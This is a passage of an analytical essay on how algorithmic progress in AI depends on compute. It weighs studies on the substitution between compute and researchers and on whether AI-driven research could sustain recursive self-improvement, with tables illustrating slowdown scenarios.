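The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train the same modern design every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so that comparison shows no progress. Some of the gains that earlier studies credited to new algorithms may therefore have come from using more compute with old ones.

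The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. The largest experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on the lines staying straight for another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Even with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, which makes that finding more reliable than the size of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, and that a similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better.

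Their study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the gain, because developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often artificial text. It notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. This is a good reason not to apply the 88% figure to recent progress.

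Future gains might not depend on scale, even if past ones did. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because developers planned to use them at that scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. No leading laboratory has tested this, because none has had to work with a fixed supply for long.

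### Compute as an input to research

Compute also affects how quickly researchers find better algorithms, because they need it to test their ideas. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed expensive. Researchers found many of them by trial and error and might not have run those experiments at twice the price.

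The effect of scarce compute on research depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. The table shows how research output changes in a standard economic model when labour grows but compute does not, assuming the two start out equally important.

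| σ | Output with 10x the labour | Output with 1,000x the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x |

A thousandfold increase in labour is worth considering because AI systems may come to do researchers' work, and a developer could run many copies of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The strength of this response gave a σ of 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes.

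They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because each computing operation became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so quickly that testing an idea at full scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. In the version based on raw compute, companies bought more compute as its price fell, which suggests substitution. In the version based on experiments, they spent a growing share of their money on large experiments even though the price of each one was rising, which suggests that they could not do without them.

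The data are too weak to decide between these versions, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which means the number of full-scale experiments never changes in their data. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second calculation, which may push its σ towards zero. In the first calculation, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, which puts it just below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

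An experiment would provide better evidence than data on past spending. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

### Whether AI research can sustain itself without more compute

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own development while compute and human labour stayed fixed. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find even better algorithms. For progress to accelerate, each round must bring a larger proportional gain than the last:

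return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues on a different scale. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises the index by 6.5 points, if efficiency helps as much as compute does. Each extra point would then have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

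The actual effect seems to be smaller. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress would not currently sustain its own acceleration, but that the effect is getting stronger.

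This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still only triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if new algorithms need more compute to deliver their full benefit, as Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest, they will raise capability less while compute is fixed, and the threshold will be higher.

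Spending more on AI agents to do research may also bring quickly diminishing returns. When METR had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model faster, they found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at higher spending. This was only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run.

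*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a theoretical model but leaves limits on training and experimental compute to future research, so even the newest work has not settled how much those limits matter.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 13.5x. Now suppose growth in training compute drops to 1.5x a year, roughly what better chips would provide on a constant budget. The table shows the estimated effect on progress under different assumptions, with each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adding 6.5 index points.

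| Assumption | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3x | 13.5x | 17 |
| Algorithmic progress does not depend on compute | 3x | 4.5x | 10 |
| Research depends equally on people and compute | 2.1x | 3.2x | 8 |
| 88% of efficiency gains depend on scale | 1.5x | 2.2x | 5 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The third row shows the rate after research has adjusted to slower growth in compute, assuming the number of researchers keeps tripling every year. The last row probably overstates the loss, because part of the 88% came from the one-time invention of the transformer.

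Progress slows in every case, to between 30% and about 60% of its original rate. If recent gains came mainly from better data, the outcome is probably closer to the second row, though producing synthetic data also takes compute.

Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result also implies that, if research depends on the number of full-scale experiments, slower growth in compute need not slow it down. When the largest models grow more slowly, the compute needed for each full-scale experiment also grows more slowly. A laboratory that keeps dividing its compute in the same way can therefore run as many experiments as before, but it cannot speed up research by adding AI researchers alone.

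If growth in compute slowed from 4.5x to 1.5x a year, developers would have to improve algorithmic efficiency 9x a year instead of 3x to keep effective compute growing 13.5x a year. Efficiency would have to double twice as often. If researchers can substitute for compute, AI systems might eventually do enough research to achieve this. If the two are complements, a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers could still be limited by how fast it can run experiments.
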